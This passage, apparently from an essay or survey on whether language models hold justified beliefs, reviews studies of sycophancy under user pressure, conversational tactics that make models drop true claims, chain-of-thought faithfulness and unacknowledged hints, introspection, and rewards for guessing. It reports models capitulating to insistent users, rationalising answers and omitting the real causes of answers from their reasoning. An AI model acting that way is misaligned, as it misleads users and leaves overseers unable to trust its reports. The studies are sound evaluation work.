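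All ten models are open-weight and modest in size, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the averages hide large differences between them. When the answer should have stayed the same, OLMo-3-7B was right 0.2% of the time and Qwen3-32B 97.8%. Size alone doesn't explain these differences, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 91.1% and Qwen3-14B only 17.1%. These results are weak evidence about the best current systems, which are much more capable and can reason at far greater length.

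Even Qwen3-32B did badly when the reasons were less obvious. Park and colleagues also used logic problems, such as deriving that Milo is an animal from the premises that every cat is an animal, that Milo is a cat and that Anna is a teacher. Withdrawing the premise about Anna should not change the answer. Qwen3-32B answered 82.2% of these problems correctly at first, but only 40.8% after a withdrawal that should have made no difference. In another set of problems, it wrote that a statement could no longer be derived and then answered "false" instead of "unknown". In AGM terms, the problem required a contraction, but the model adopted the opposite belief.

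Fine-tuning had a much larger effect than instructions. Park and colleagues trained five models on examples of withdrawals with the correct answers. On the candidate task, all five were then right at least 98.8% of the time when the answer should stay the same, including Qwen3-14B, which rose from 17.1% to 99.8%. Training on each of the other three tasks raised scores on that same task by an average of 32 to 53 points. But training on the candidate task improved the other tasks by only 2 to 6 points on average, and it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 10.8 points on the logic problems like the one about Milo.

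The models may have learned a shortcut from the candidate task. After the priority is withdrawn, the right answer is always the highest scorer, so a model can succeed by choosing the highest scorer whenever a statement is withdrawn, without keeping track of the reasons for its choices. Researchers could test for this by sometimes withdrawing an irrelevant statement and leaving the priority in place. A model that had learned the shortcut would then choose the highest scorer even though someone else still had priority.

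## Keeping a belief under pressure that is not evidence

When a user withdraws a statement, the reasons for an answer may have changed. In many conversations, though, the user only adds pressure by repeating a claim, sounding hurt, or saying that everybody knows it. Someone with an epistemic commitment to a belief keeps it under such pressure but gives it up when given a good reason. A good test includes both cases, preferably about the same claim, because a dogmatist would keep the belief in both and a pushover would drop it in both.

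| Claim | A reason to change it | Pressure without a reason |
|---|---|---|
| The last train leaves at 11:40 | A passenger shows Anna today's notice about engineering works | The passenger says for the third time that it leaves at midnight |
| The sensors at this junction detect metal | The engineer who installed them sends the manual, which describes a pressure plate | A driver says everybody knows that they weigh the cars |
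| This proof is valid | A student points to a step that doesn't follow | The student says a real friend would admit that it's wrong |

What people say is often evidence, so insistence isn't always worthless. If the passenger works for the railway, Anna should take the first remark seriously. But a passenger who is confidently wrong will repeat the claim about as readily as one who is right, so by Bayes' rule the third repetition should barely change Anna's credence. Giving up a well-supported claim under this sort of pressure is capitulation. Researchers use "sycophancy" for a general tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth.

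In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that sets a user's insistence against written evidence. They used only questions that a model answered correctly on its own, and chose two wrong answers for each. A user insisted on one, and a passage in the prompt supported the other. When the prompt contained both, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, gave the passage's answer 44.0% of the time and the user's 22.5%. The benchmark counts the passage's answer as correct, even though the researchers falsified the passage, for instance by swapping a name. A model that accepted every document would get full marks, so the benchmark tests whether a model ranks documents above insistence, but not whether it judges documents well.

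A model's firmness should also depend on its confidence. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes the modest standard that, on average, a model shouldn't defer to users more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. A model can meet this standard whether it is generally deferential or stubborn.

### Core beliefs and the dialogue trees

Sokol and colleagues tested claims that a believer should be especially reluctant to drop. They call a belief core if many other beliefs depend on it, so that giving it up would mean revising many of them. Someone can be certain of what they ate for breakfast, but that belief isn't core because hardly anything else depends on it. Wittgenstein thought that some beliefs, such as "I have hands", are so basic that they help determine what counts as evidence.

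The researchers began each conversation with one of five false statements: the Earth is flat, the Apollo landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false, or 2 + 2 = 5. The model rejected it. They then used four kinds of challenge, and the model's replies determined which branch the conversation took:

- Epistemic challenges told the model that it only repeats its training data and can't check it.
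- Relational challenges asked it to trust the user, as a partner would, over "anonymous texts".
- Concession challenges took something it had admitted, such as uncertainty, and demanded that it apply this to the claim.
- Meta-argumentative challenges described how the model was arguing and ignored what it said.

None of these is evidence about Spain or the shape of the Earth. A model counted as capitulating if it stated the false claim or openly suspended judgment, but not if it reasoned from the claim as a hypothesis.

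All eight models from October 2025 gave in, typically within three to eight turns. The eight successors tested in February 2026 varied much more. Sokol and colleagues report in the March 2026 supplement that GPT-5 mini gave up all five beliefs, while GPT-5.2 gave up none in 65 turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also held out. The most effective challenge was a request for "faithful leaning", which meant basing the conversation on the user's perspective instead of unverifiable data. It produced the first failure in 12 of 19 cases. Opus 4.6 responded to it by listing the steps of the manipulation.

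In the March abstract, Sokol and colleagues wrote that the newer models "still failed under pressure" and that all current models fall short of human-level cognition. The October 2026 revision of the paper reports that every model eventually gave way, including those that had resisted, once the researchers combined sceptical and meta-argumentative arguments. But it concludes only that models didn't protect these claims in every conversation, and says this doesn't establish that they lack core beliefs. GPT-5.2's clean record comes from the March supplement, so it doesn't cover everything the researchers tried. Neither version covers the models of late 2026.

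The October chart also marks a failure if a model gave way in any one of five runs, so it shows that failure was possible but not how common it was. It counts suspending judgment and affirming the user's claim as the same failure, though they are quite different. The sceptical argument was that a model can't check its own reasoning without relying on it. People can't either, and most of them would admit that they have no answer to the sceptic and go on believing that 2 + 2 = 4. According to the revision, none of the models did this at the point where they gave way. A model that suspends judgment is at least following the argument, though it is a poor one. The argument gives no reason to affirm that Barcelona is the capital, because it counts just as much against the user's claim.

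### The friendly character

The March supplement also describes a test in which Sokol and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to be "friendly" and then challenged it about the Moon landing. After a long exchange that included philosophical arguments and personal attacks, the model withdrew its claim that the landing happened, though it never said the landing was fake. It wrote that it had no justified precise credence in the landing, and that if the user demanded a number, 0.5 could stand for withholding judgment.

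The researchers argue that people with genuine core beliefs usually keep them when their social setting or outward personality changes. Because GPT-5.2 could stop resisting when it played a character, they conclude that its earlier arguments were rhetorical tools and that it had no genuine core beliefs.

This is a lot to conclude from one model and one claim. The arguments in that conversation might also have worked on GPT-5.2's default character. The October revision makes that more likely, because it reports that every model eventually gave way and doesn't attribute the result to friendliness. The revision also leaves the test out of its main text and weakens the reasoning behind it. In March, the researchers suggested that developers had simply trained the models not to give way on well-known facts. In October, they wrote that a commitment from later training could be as central as one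 from pre-training, and that what matters is whether it withstands unfamiliar kinds of pressure.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, provide broader evidence that friendliness makes models less reliable. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on replies rewritten to sound warmer without changing the content. The warm versions' error rate on factual and medical questions was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. Training two of the models to sound cold did little or no harm, which suggests that warmth was the cause. Instructing models to be warm, which is closer to the GPT-5.2 test, had smaller and less consistent effects. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the research, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase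 sycophancy* (2026), mentions that warm models even cast doubt on the Moon landing. But these models are now old, and most of their correct answers stayed correct after the warmth training.

How firmly people stick to a belief also depends on who is around them. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the length of a line. *The power of social influence* explains that each participant first heard six of Asch's confederates give the wrong answer. *Manufacturing Pessimism* reports that about 75% of participants went along with the group at least once, although about 68% of the answers under pressure were independent. If a single failure counts as capitulation, three-quarters of these people capitulated. Yet nobody concludes that they had no beliefs about the line, since people often comply in public without agreeing in private. The comparison has limits, because the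 length of a line is hardly a core belief, six people who agree are some evidence, and nobody has put people through Sokol and colleagues' conversations.

The inference also depends on what holds the belief. If each character or each conversation holds its own beliefs, the friendly GPT-5.2 and the default one are different believers, and a failure by one doesn't show that the other never believed the Moon landing happened. If the weights hold the belief, they may have stored the same one in both cases, since they were identical, while the instructions changed what the model wrote. The inference works best if the whole product holds the belief, because the product should keep its commitments whatever tone it adopts.

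Even if the character is the holder, the friendly character gave up its own claim during the conversation, so its commitment was weak at best. And if a one-line instruction can replace one believer with another, users can't rely on the first one's firmness.

### How often models give way

Tang and colleagues, who ran the traffic-light conversation, also measured how often models fail, using 100 false factual assumptions and 100 stereotypes. The table gives the number of conversations in which each model had given in by turns 5 and 25. These counts include the two to eight factual questions that each model got wrong at the start.

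| Model | False facts, turn 5 | False facts, turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 5 | Stereotypes, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-5.6 Terra would have looked immune to stereotypes in a five-turn test. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave way on 50 factual questions by turn 5 when the simulated user adapted each message to the model's last reply, compared with 20 when the user followed a fixed script. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own, but it agreed with a human on 88% of a sample.

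The simulated user chose from 23 kinds of fallacy, or simply contradicted the model. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them, compared with 20.0% for logical fallacies and 21.6% for plain contradiction. One would expect close to the opposite from a believer who responds to reasons, because even a bad argument addresses the topic, whereas an emotional appeal need not.

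Tang and colleagues suggest that models resisted pressure better on stereotypes because their training explicitly penalises endorsing them, while nothing comparable teaches models to defend a fact against a persistent user. Even with stereotypes, a model sometimes refused to endorse one but recommended acting on it. One reply told a traveller to act as if everyone in a country were out to get them, which is advice that someone who had really rejected the stereotype wouldn't give.

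In most cases where a model stopped defending a correct position, that position still appeared in the reasoning it wrote before its reply. On factual questions, Tang and colleagues found this in 83% of the failures they examined for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. These failures look more like insincerity than a change of belief, though a claim can appear in a model's reasoning without the model believing it.

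### Drift as the context grows

A model's stated views can also change when nobody is pressing it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them a long task, and asked again. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated views after ten rounds of discussion in which another model argued for the opposite side on moral dilemmas and questions of safety. Many of these questions have no agreed answer, and the other model may have given good reasons, so this figure doesn't measure either capitulation or drift without argument.

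Without an opponent, the changes were smaller. In one task, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers, and Grok 4 changed 27.2%. When the models researched a topic online instead, GPT-5 changed only 1.7%. This suggests that asking GPT-5 the same questions twice changes few answers, so most of the 13.5% probably came from the reading.

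Changing one's mind after reading a book can be reasonable, so Geng and colleagues tested whether the models were responding to relevant content by masking the sentences closest in meaning to each question. On ten selected questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, with or without 200 of those sentences masked. With progressive texts, masking 200 sentences reduced the figure from 70% to 53%. The researchers conclude that the general framing of the texts caused most of the change. However, Grok 4 changed its answers just as often when it saw only the 200 relevant sentences. Either those sentences or the rest of the text seems to have been enough to change its answers, so the results don't show that the model was ignoring reasons. All of these models date from 2025.

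### Training a model to resist and to relent

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models often become more sycophantic after training on human ratings, which is meant to improve their behavior. Users seem to share the raters' preference for agreeable answers. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which chatbots were 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's view, and participants preferred the flattering chatbots.

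Training a model only to resist persuasion can make it dogmatic. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of training on Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model. Both used pairs of replies and made the better reply in each pair more likely. One version of the model was trained only on examples of resisting misleading persuasion, while the other was also trained on examples of accepting valid corrections. The researchers then tried to persuade each version over three turns, on multiple-choice questions about academic knowledge and safety.

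| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge: right answers given up | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers given up | Safety: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| Instructed to be cautious | 95% | 99% | 81% | 87% |
| Trained only to resist | 7% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Trained to resist and accept | 74% | 89% | 14% | 70% |

On questions of knowledge, the original model accepted almost every correction, but it also accepted almost every falsehood, so it wasn't responding to reasons. Training it only to resist made it reject nearly every attempt to change its position. Training it both to resist falsehoods and to accept corrections worked well for safety but much less so for knowledge, where it still gave up about three-quarters of its right answers.

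The difference may come from the model's knowledge. Both kinds of persuasion began by stating the "correct" answer, and the same language model wrote most of the supporting arguments, so their style did little to show which answers were true. The model needed some knowledge of the subject to distinguish a correction from a falsehood, and it had initially answered only 37% of the knowledge questions correctly. Safe answers are probably easier to recognise. The model may have learned to stick to whichever answer sounds safe, without getting better at weighing reasons.

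Emotional appeals were the least effective kind of persuasion in these tests but the most effective in the 25-turn conversations. Both the models and the measures differed. Tan and colleagues recorded which option a model chose when they asked the question again, and a sad message may soften a model's wording more easily than it changes that choice.

Results also vary by model. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned several older models on conversations in which they had given in. Afterwards, GPT-4o-mini resisted misleading persuasion in 98.6% of cases, and Mistral 7B improved from 35.7% to 79.3%, but Llama models stayed below 14%. These scores measure only resistance, so a model that had learned to reject every correction would have scored just as well. Asking models to state their confidence, which helps people hold on to their beliefs, made the models give in sooner.

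He and Xu's team found a remedy that requires no training. A program first asks the model to quote the parts of a prompt that apply pressure and the parts that supply relevant information. The model then answers the original prompt while the program reduces its attention to the first group and increases its attention to the second. If a group of tokens receives a share s of the attention, multiplying their weights by λ changes the share to

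s′ = λs / (1 + (λ − 1)s)

With s = 0.4 and λ = 0.25, for example, the share falls to about 0.14. When the user and the passage disagreed, the method reduced how often Qwen3.5-9B followed the user from 22.5% to 5.5% and raised how often it followed the passage from 44.0% to 58.2%. Changing the attention to randomly chosen tokens helped far less, so the model's own sorting mattered. The method also helped newer and larger models, including Qwen3.8-27B.

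Qwen3.5-9B could therefore distinguish pressure from information fairly well when a program prompted it to, but it often failed to use the distinction when answering a question on its own. Other models similarly wrote proof steps that they rejected when asked about them. The program partly corrected Qwen3.5-9B's failure, but the added firmness belongs to the combined system and would disappear without the program.

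## Justification: whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model can resist every kind of pressure and still not believe its claim for the reasons it gives. People also give reasons that aren't their real ones. Suppose a manager, Paul, interviews an applicant who reminds him of someone he dislikes, and concludes that she would do the job badly. When a colleague asks why, Paul points out that she has never led a team. This is a good reason for his conclusion, but it isn't why he reached it. Last year he hired two people who had never led a team either.

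Philosophers use the term "basing" for the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone actually holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, they generally think that a belief is justified only if it is based on a reason, and most often analyse basing as a kind of causation. Not every cause of a belief counts as a reason for which it is held. In Alvin Plantinga's example, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets flustered and spills hot tea on their leg. The belief that they see Sylvia helped to cause the belief that their leg hurts, but it isn't their reason for it. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists an alternative that is easier to test, on which a belief is based on a reason if the believer is disposed to revise or abandon the belief when they lose that reason. Paul fails this test because he would find some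 other fault if he learned that the applicant had led a team for years.

Paul may be sincere. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described people who judged identical pairs of stockings. They most often preferred the pair furthest to the right, but never mentioned its position when explaining why. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites this work as a human parallel to the way models explain themselves. So a speaker who gives the wrong reasons may still hold beliefs, but speakers' explanations are weak evidence of what their beliefs are based on.

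### What would justify a model's belief

A cashier might detect forged banknotes by touch and nearly always be right, yet be unable to say what she feels. Many internalists hold that a belief is justified only by reasons the believer can access, so they would want something more from her, such as knowledge of her own track record. Reliabilists require only that the process that produced the belief usually yields true ones.

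Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, applies both views to neural networks. The difficulty for internalists is that a network doesn't seem to contain anyone who could have the reasons. A person's neurons can't cite reasons either, but the person can cite and reassess them. Thalmann finds nothing in a network that corresponds to the person. An internalist could instead treat the network's output probabilities as credences and ask how well its training supports them. Thalmann describes classifiers that do something similar, outputting "I know" when similar training examples agree with the verdict, "I may know" when the examples are mixed, and "I don't know" when there is no suitable support.

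Thalmann's objection is less convincing for a chatbot that reasons in writing. If a conversation can hold a belief, the reasons for that belief can be in the context, where the model can quote them, check them and take them back. But they are the reasons for the model's answer only if they affect it.

Reliabilism is easier for a model to satisfy because it doesn't require the model to have access to reasons, but it is hard to decide which process has to be reliable. Thalmann discusses a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs labelled "criminal" or "non-criminal". When shown one photograph of each kind, it gave the one labelled "criminal" the higher score about 95% of the time. However, no accepted science connects crime to the shape of a mouth. If the two sets of photographs happened to differ in lighting or expression, the network would be reliable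 on those photographs but useless on others. The philosopher Juan Durán therefore also looks for support outside the network, including technical testing, a basis in accepted theory and scrutiny by other researchers.

DeepSeek V4 Pro initially answered most of Tang and colleagues' factual questions correctly, so a reliabilist could count those answers as justified. But it gave up most of them when a user kept disagreeing in the same conversation. Whether its process for answering factual questions is reliable therefore depends on whether the user's disagreement counts as part of that process.

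### Whether written reasoning reflects what produced the answer

Suppose a model picks B in answer to a chemistry question. Researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor favours C, and the model switches to C. The remark very probably caused the change, so the model should mention the professor if it reports its reasoning honestly. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested two models with six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

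Both models are now old. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The table covers the 10,276 cases in which a worded hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning openly depended on the hint. A second method searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and used three other models only if it found none.

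| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
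| This came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Claude Sonnet 4's count, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints overall, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates depend heavily on the definition of acknowledgment. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't present that opinion as the reason for the answer.

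These rates don't show that models have become more honest since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost double its earlier figure, but Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser definition and possible updates to the model explain the difference. An unsure model can also switch to the suggested answer by chance, so the hint may not have caused some of the unacknowledged changes. This matters most for the hint about an earlier conversation, where only 650 of nearly 6,000 answers changed.

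Young also counted keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the answer did so in only 28.6%, and Young suggests that models suppress what they have recognised. Some of this gap may be harmless, because the prompt asked for one option, and a short answer may contain no reasons. Even then, a user who reads only the answer won't learn about the hint.

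Researchers can sometimes trace the real cause of a model's answer inside the network. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, added 36 and 59, one group of internal features estimated the sum at roughly 92, while another computed that the last digit was 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

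In a harder problem, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate, and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the working changed to match. But when the problem instead used the square root of 0.64, which the model could calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. So the same model can reason to a conclusion in one case and rationalise in another, and its written working doesn't show which it is doing.

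Another method is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions written by small open models, changed one step, such as a 2 to a 7, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, the changed step led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time for school mathematics, 22.3% for exam questions on general knowledge, and 40.9% for hard reasoning tasks. When they changed only numbers, the rate reached 64.5% on difficult arithmetic.

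Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning affects a model's answer on hard problems but not on easy ones. The evidence for the claim about easy problems is weaker, because a model that ignores an obvious error in its reasoning may still be relying on the rest of it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to complete a task, but that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

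### Testing the reasons a model gives afterwards

A model that explains its answer afterward does so through a further computation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that this computation isn't guaranteed to use whatever determined the answer, since the model could construct a plausible story from the answer alone. An explanation that omits a cause of the answer doesn't prove that the model constructed it this way, because the model might have drawn on the cause without naming it.

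*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tests for something close to basing. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose a film using short descriptions, and it said it had rejected *The Hole in the Wall* because the description didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its choice.

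The overall results were less clear. In one test with three small models, supplying the fact the model said was missing changed its choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. A test with three other models didn't confirm this. Irrelevant sentences also had more effect when Rastogi added them to the option the model had criticised than to one it hadn't mentioned, so some of the changes were unrelated to the stated reason. About 32% of specific complaints were false, because the description already contained the supposedly missing fact.

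An explanation can also be useful without being a complete account of the cause. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether explanations help to predict what a model will do next. A model might decide, for example, that a patient has heart disease. Another model then predicts its verdict on a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is

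NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors and scores 0.33. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Explanations from other models that had given the same verdict helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of self-knowledge, but a model's habits may also shape its explanations and decisions in similar ways without the model detecting anything about itself.

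Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course, citing the respectable principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it dropped that principle, as Paul had dropped his, and swerved into the men.

Companies' reports don't yet allow a fair comparison between the leading models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that Anthropic and OpenAI both report tests of faithfulness but use different methods, and that Google DeepMind doesn't report such tests systematically in its safety framework reports.

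### Whether models can detect their own states

A model could explain itself accurately if it had some access to its internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested for such access by adding the activation pattern of a known concept to a model's activations and asking what it noticed. Models sometimes detected the addition and named the concept, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. Some models could also use traces of their earlier intentions to tell their own output from words the researcher had inserted into their replies.

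Correctly naming a concept isn't enough for introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out four conditions, following Lindsey:

- The report describes the internal state accurately.
- Changing the state would change the report.
- This influence stays inside the network, so the model isn't inferring its state from text it has already written.
- The report comes from a representation of the state itself and doesn't merely translate the state into words.

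The fourth condition is the hardest to establish, because adding the pattern for "bread" may make that word more likely even if the model has noticed nothing about itself. The study still concludes that models process information about their internal states before answering, in a way that fits this condition.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more sceptical. They found that models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from manipulation of the input, so the models may only have been detecting that something was unusual. In another kind of test, models had to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. Classifiers given only the input did just as well, so success didn't require introspection.

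Models can also misjudge what they know. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered 98.3% of questions about a teammate's knowledge correctly, but only 52.5% of questions about its own. The chat version of GPT-5.2 scored 100% and 52.5%, respectively.

A good explanation of a mistake also doesn't show that a model knows when to be confident. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six leading models could judge an author's age. In one part of the test, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence. Once it learned the truth, it wrote the most self-critical explanations, mentioning stereotypes in 68 of 114. Each session started afresh, so it couldn't learn from these explanations. But its ability to describe the bias fluently hadn't lowered its confidence beforehand.

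*Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence on introspection mixed, which seems fair. Even the positive results mostly concern simple states, and detecting an added concept is much easier than knowing which of several reasons determined an answer.

### Confusing what someone believes with what is true

To assess its reasons, a believer has to distinguish "I believe this" from "this is true". Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested whether models distinguish what a user believes from what is true. In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou gives the example of a user who believes that humans use only 10% of their brains. If the user asks what fraction of the brain they believe humans use, ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth instead of answering.

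Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes a study that tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. Models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true, and older models were 38.6% less likely. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that…", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6% for false beliefs. So these models could represent a false belief, but often failed to acknowledge one when the user held it.

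Later models still had this problem in August 2026. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested ten open-weight models, including the Qwen 3.5 family, with questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, but accuracy was 28 percentage points lower when X was false. The gap grew to 50 points for "I vaguely remember", though answering no is more defensible there, because strictly nobody can remember something that never happened. It was also 49 points for "I am certain", even though people can be certain of things that are false.

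The models seem to have been answering whether X was true instead of the question they were asked. Much of their written reasoning checked X's truth, and when X was false, that reasoning led to the right answer only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for other reasoning. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false beliefs from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and three similar expressions. This is good evidence that the models have the concept of a false belief but don't reliably use it. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the closed models from the leading companies. In the self-knowledge study, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered every question about a teammate's false belief, but models were already good at questions about third parties in 2025.

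### A proof that no human had

A computer-checked proof leaves little doubt that a good reason for the result exists. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each on up to three variables. Lance Fortnow reports in his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a proof checked by the program Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

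A system that releases only results that pass a proof checker is the hardest case for someone who denies that AI systems can have justified beliefs. A reliabilist could hardly ask for a more reliable process. An internalist wants accessible reasons, and the model can read, quote and defend the proof line by line. It is still uncertain whether the system believes the result and, if so, whether it does so because of the proof.

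The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a lawyer who believes that his client is innocent of a murder because fortune-telling cards say so. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that proves the client's innocence. He recognises that the argument is sound, but the crimes are so grisly that the argument could never have convinced him without the cards. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because the lawyer's belief comes only from the cards.

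A model could be in the lawyer's position if training had inclined it to claim a refutation whether or not it had a valid proof. Researchers could test this by introducing a flaw into one lemma. If the model withdrew its claim until it had repaired the lemma, its claim would rest on the proof in Bondy's sense. Jia and Mu's results are only partly encouraging, because on hard problems the models' answers depended on the written steps even when those steps were wrong. A proof checker catches such errors and lets the model try again, so the combined system responds to reasons better than the model alone.

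The answer also depends on what holds the belief. In the conversation that produced the proof, the proof is in the context and can support the conclusion. In a new conversation, a model with the same weights starts without the proof and might even defend the old hypothesis. A later model trained on news of the refutation, but not on the proof, could assert the result much as most people accept theorems because experts do.

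This affects who first knew about the refutation, though not whether it is correct. If knowledge requires belief, then before any human had read the proof, either the system knew that the hypothesis was false or nobody did. A sceptic can consistently say that nobody did, and compare the proof to an unopened letter. Thalmann similarly treats a network as an instrument whose outputs can carry knowledge, while the competence belongs mainly to the people and institutions that train, test and correct it. The comparison with a letter is imperfect, though, because whoever wrote the letter knew its contents.

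Whether the system's claims rest on its reasons matters more when no checker is available. Someone who reads the refutation can rely on Lean and ignore what the model believes. Lean can't check the same model's advice about heart attacks, so anyone who asks for that advice needs the model to withdraw it if the reasons for it turn out to be wrong.

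## Changes in training

Models often give answers without good reasons, and give up answers that have them. One likely cause is that their training rewards something else.

Rewards explain some failures better than others. Human raters prefer agreeable answers, which helps explain why models give way to insistent users. Many tests unintentionally give a model a higher score for inventing a birthday than for saying "I don't know". But no sensible reward favours an invalid proof step, so incentives probably don't explain why models write steps that they themselves reject.

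Changing the reward doesn't always produce the intended improvement. Models that practised on withdrawn evidence may have learned a shortcut, and a model trained only to resist persuasion also rejected corrections. It is similarly unclear whether any new training method makes a model better at tracking the truth or only better at whatever the method measures.

### Rewards for guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

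Kalai and colleagues trace some of a model's errors to pre-training. Text that mentions someone's birthday usually gives a date, so a model that imitates the text well will also give a date, whether or not it has learned the right one. They prove a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. The bound relies on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed. The bound doesn't predict errors about national capitals, which the text mentions many times.

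Later training could teach models to say that they don't know, but the usual way of grading them discourages it. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It knows 60 of the answers and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the others. Its expected results are:

| | Right | Wrong | Score if mistakes cost nothing | Score if a mistake costs 1 point | Score if a mistake costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
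| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 70 | 40 | −20 |
| Admits it doesn't know | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

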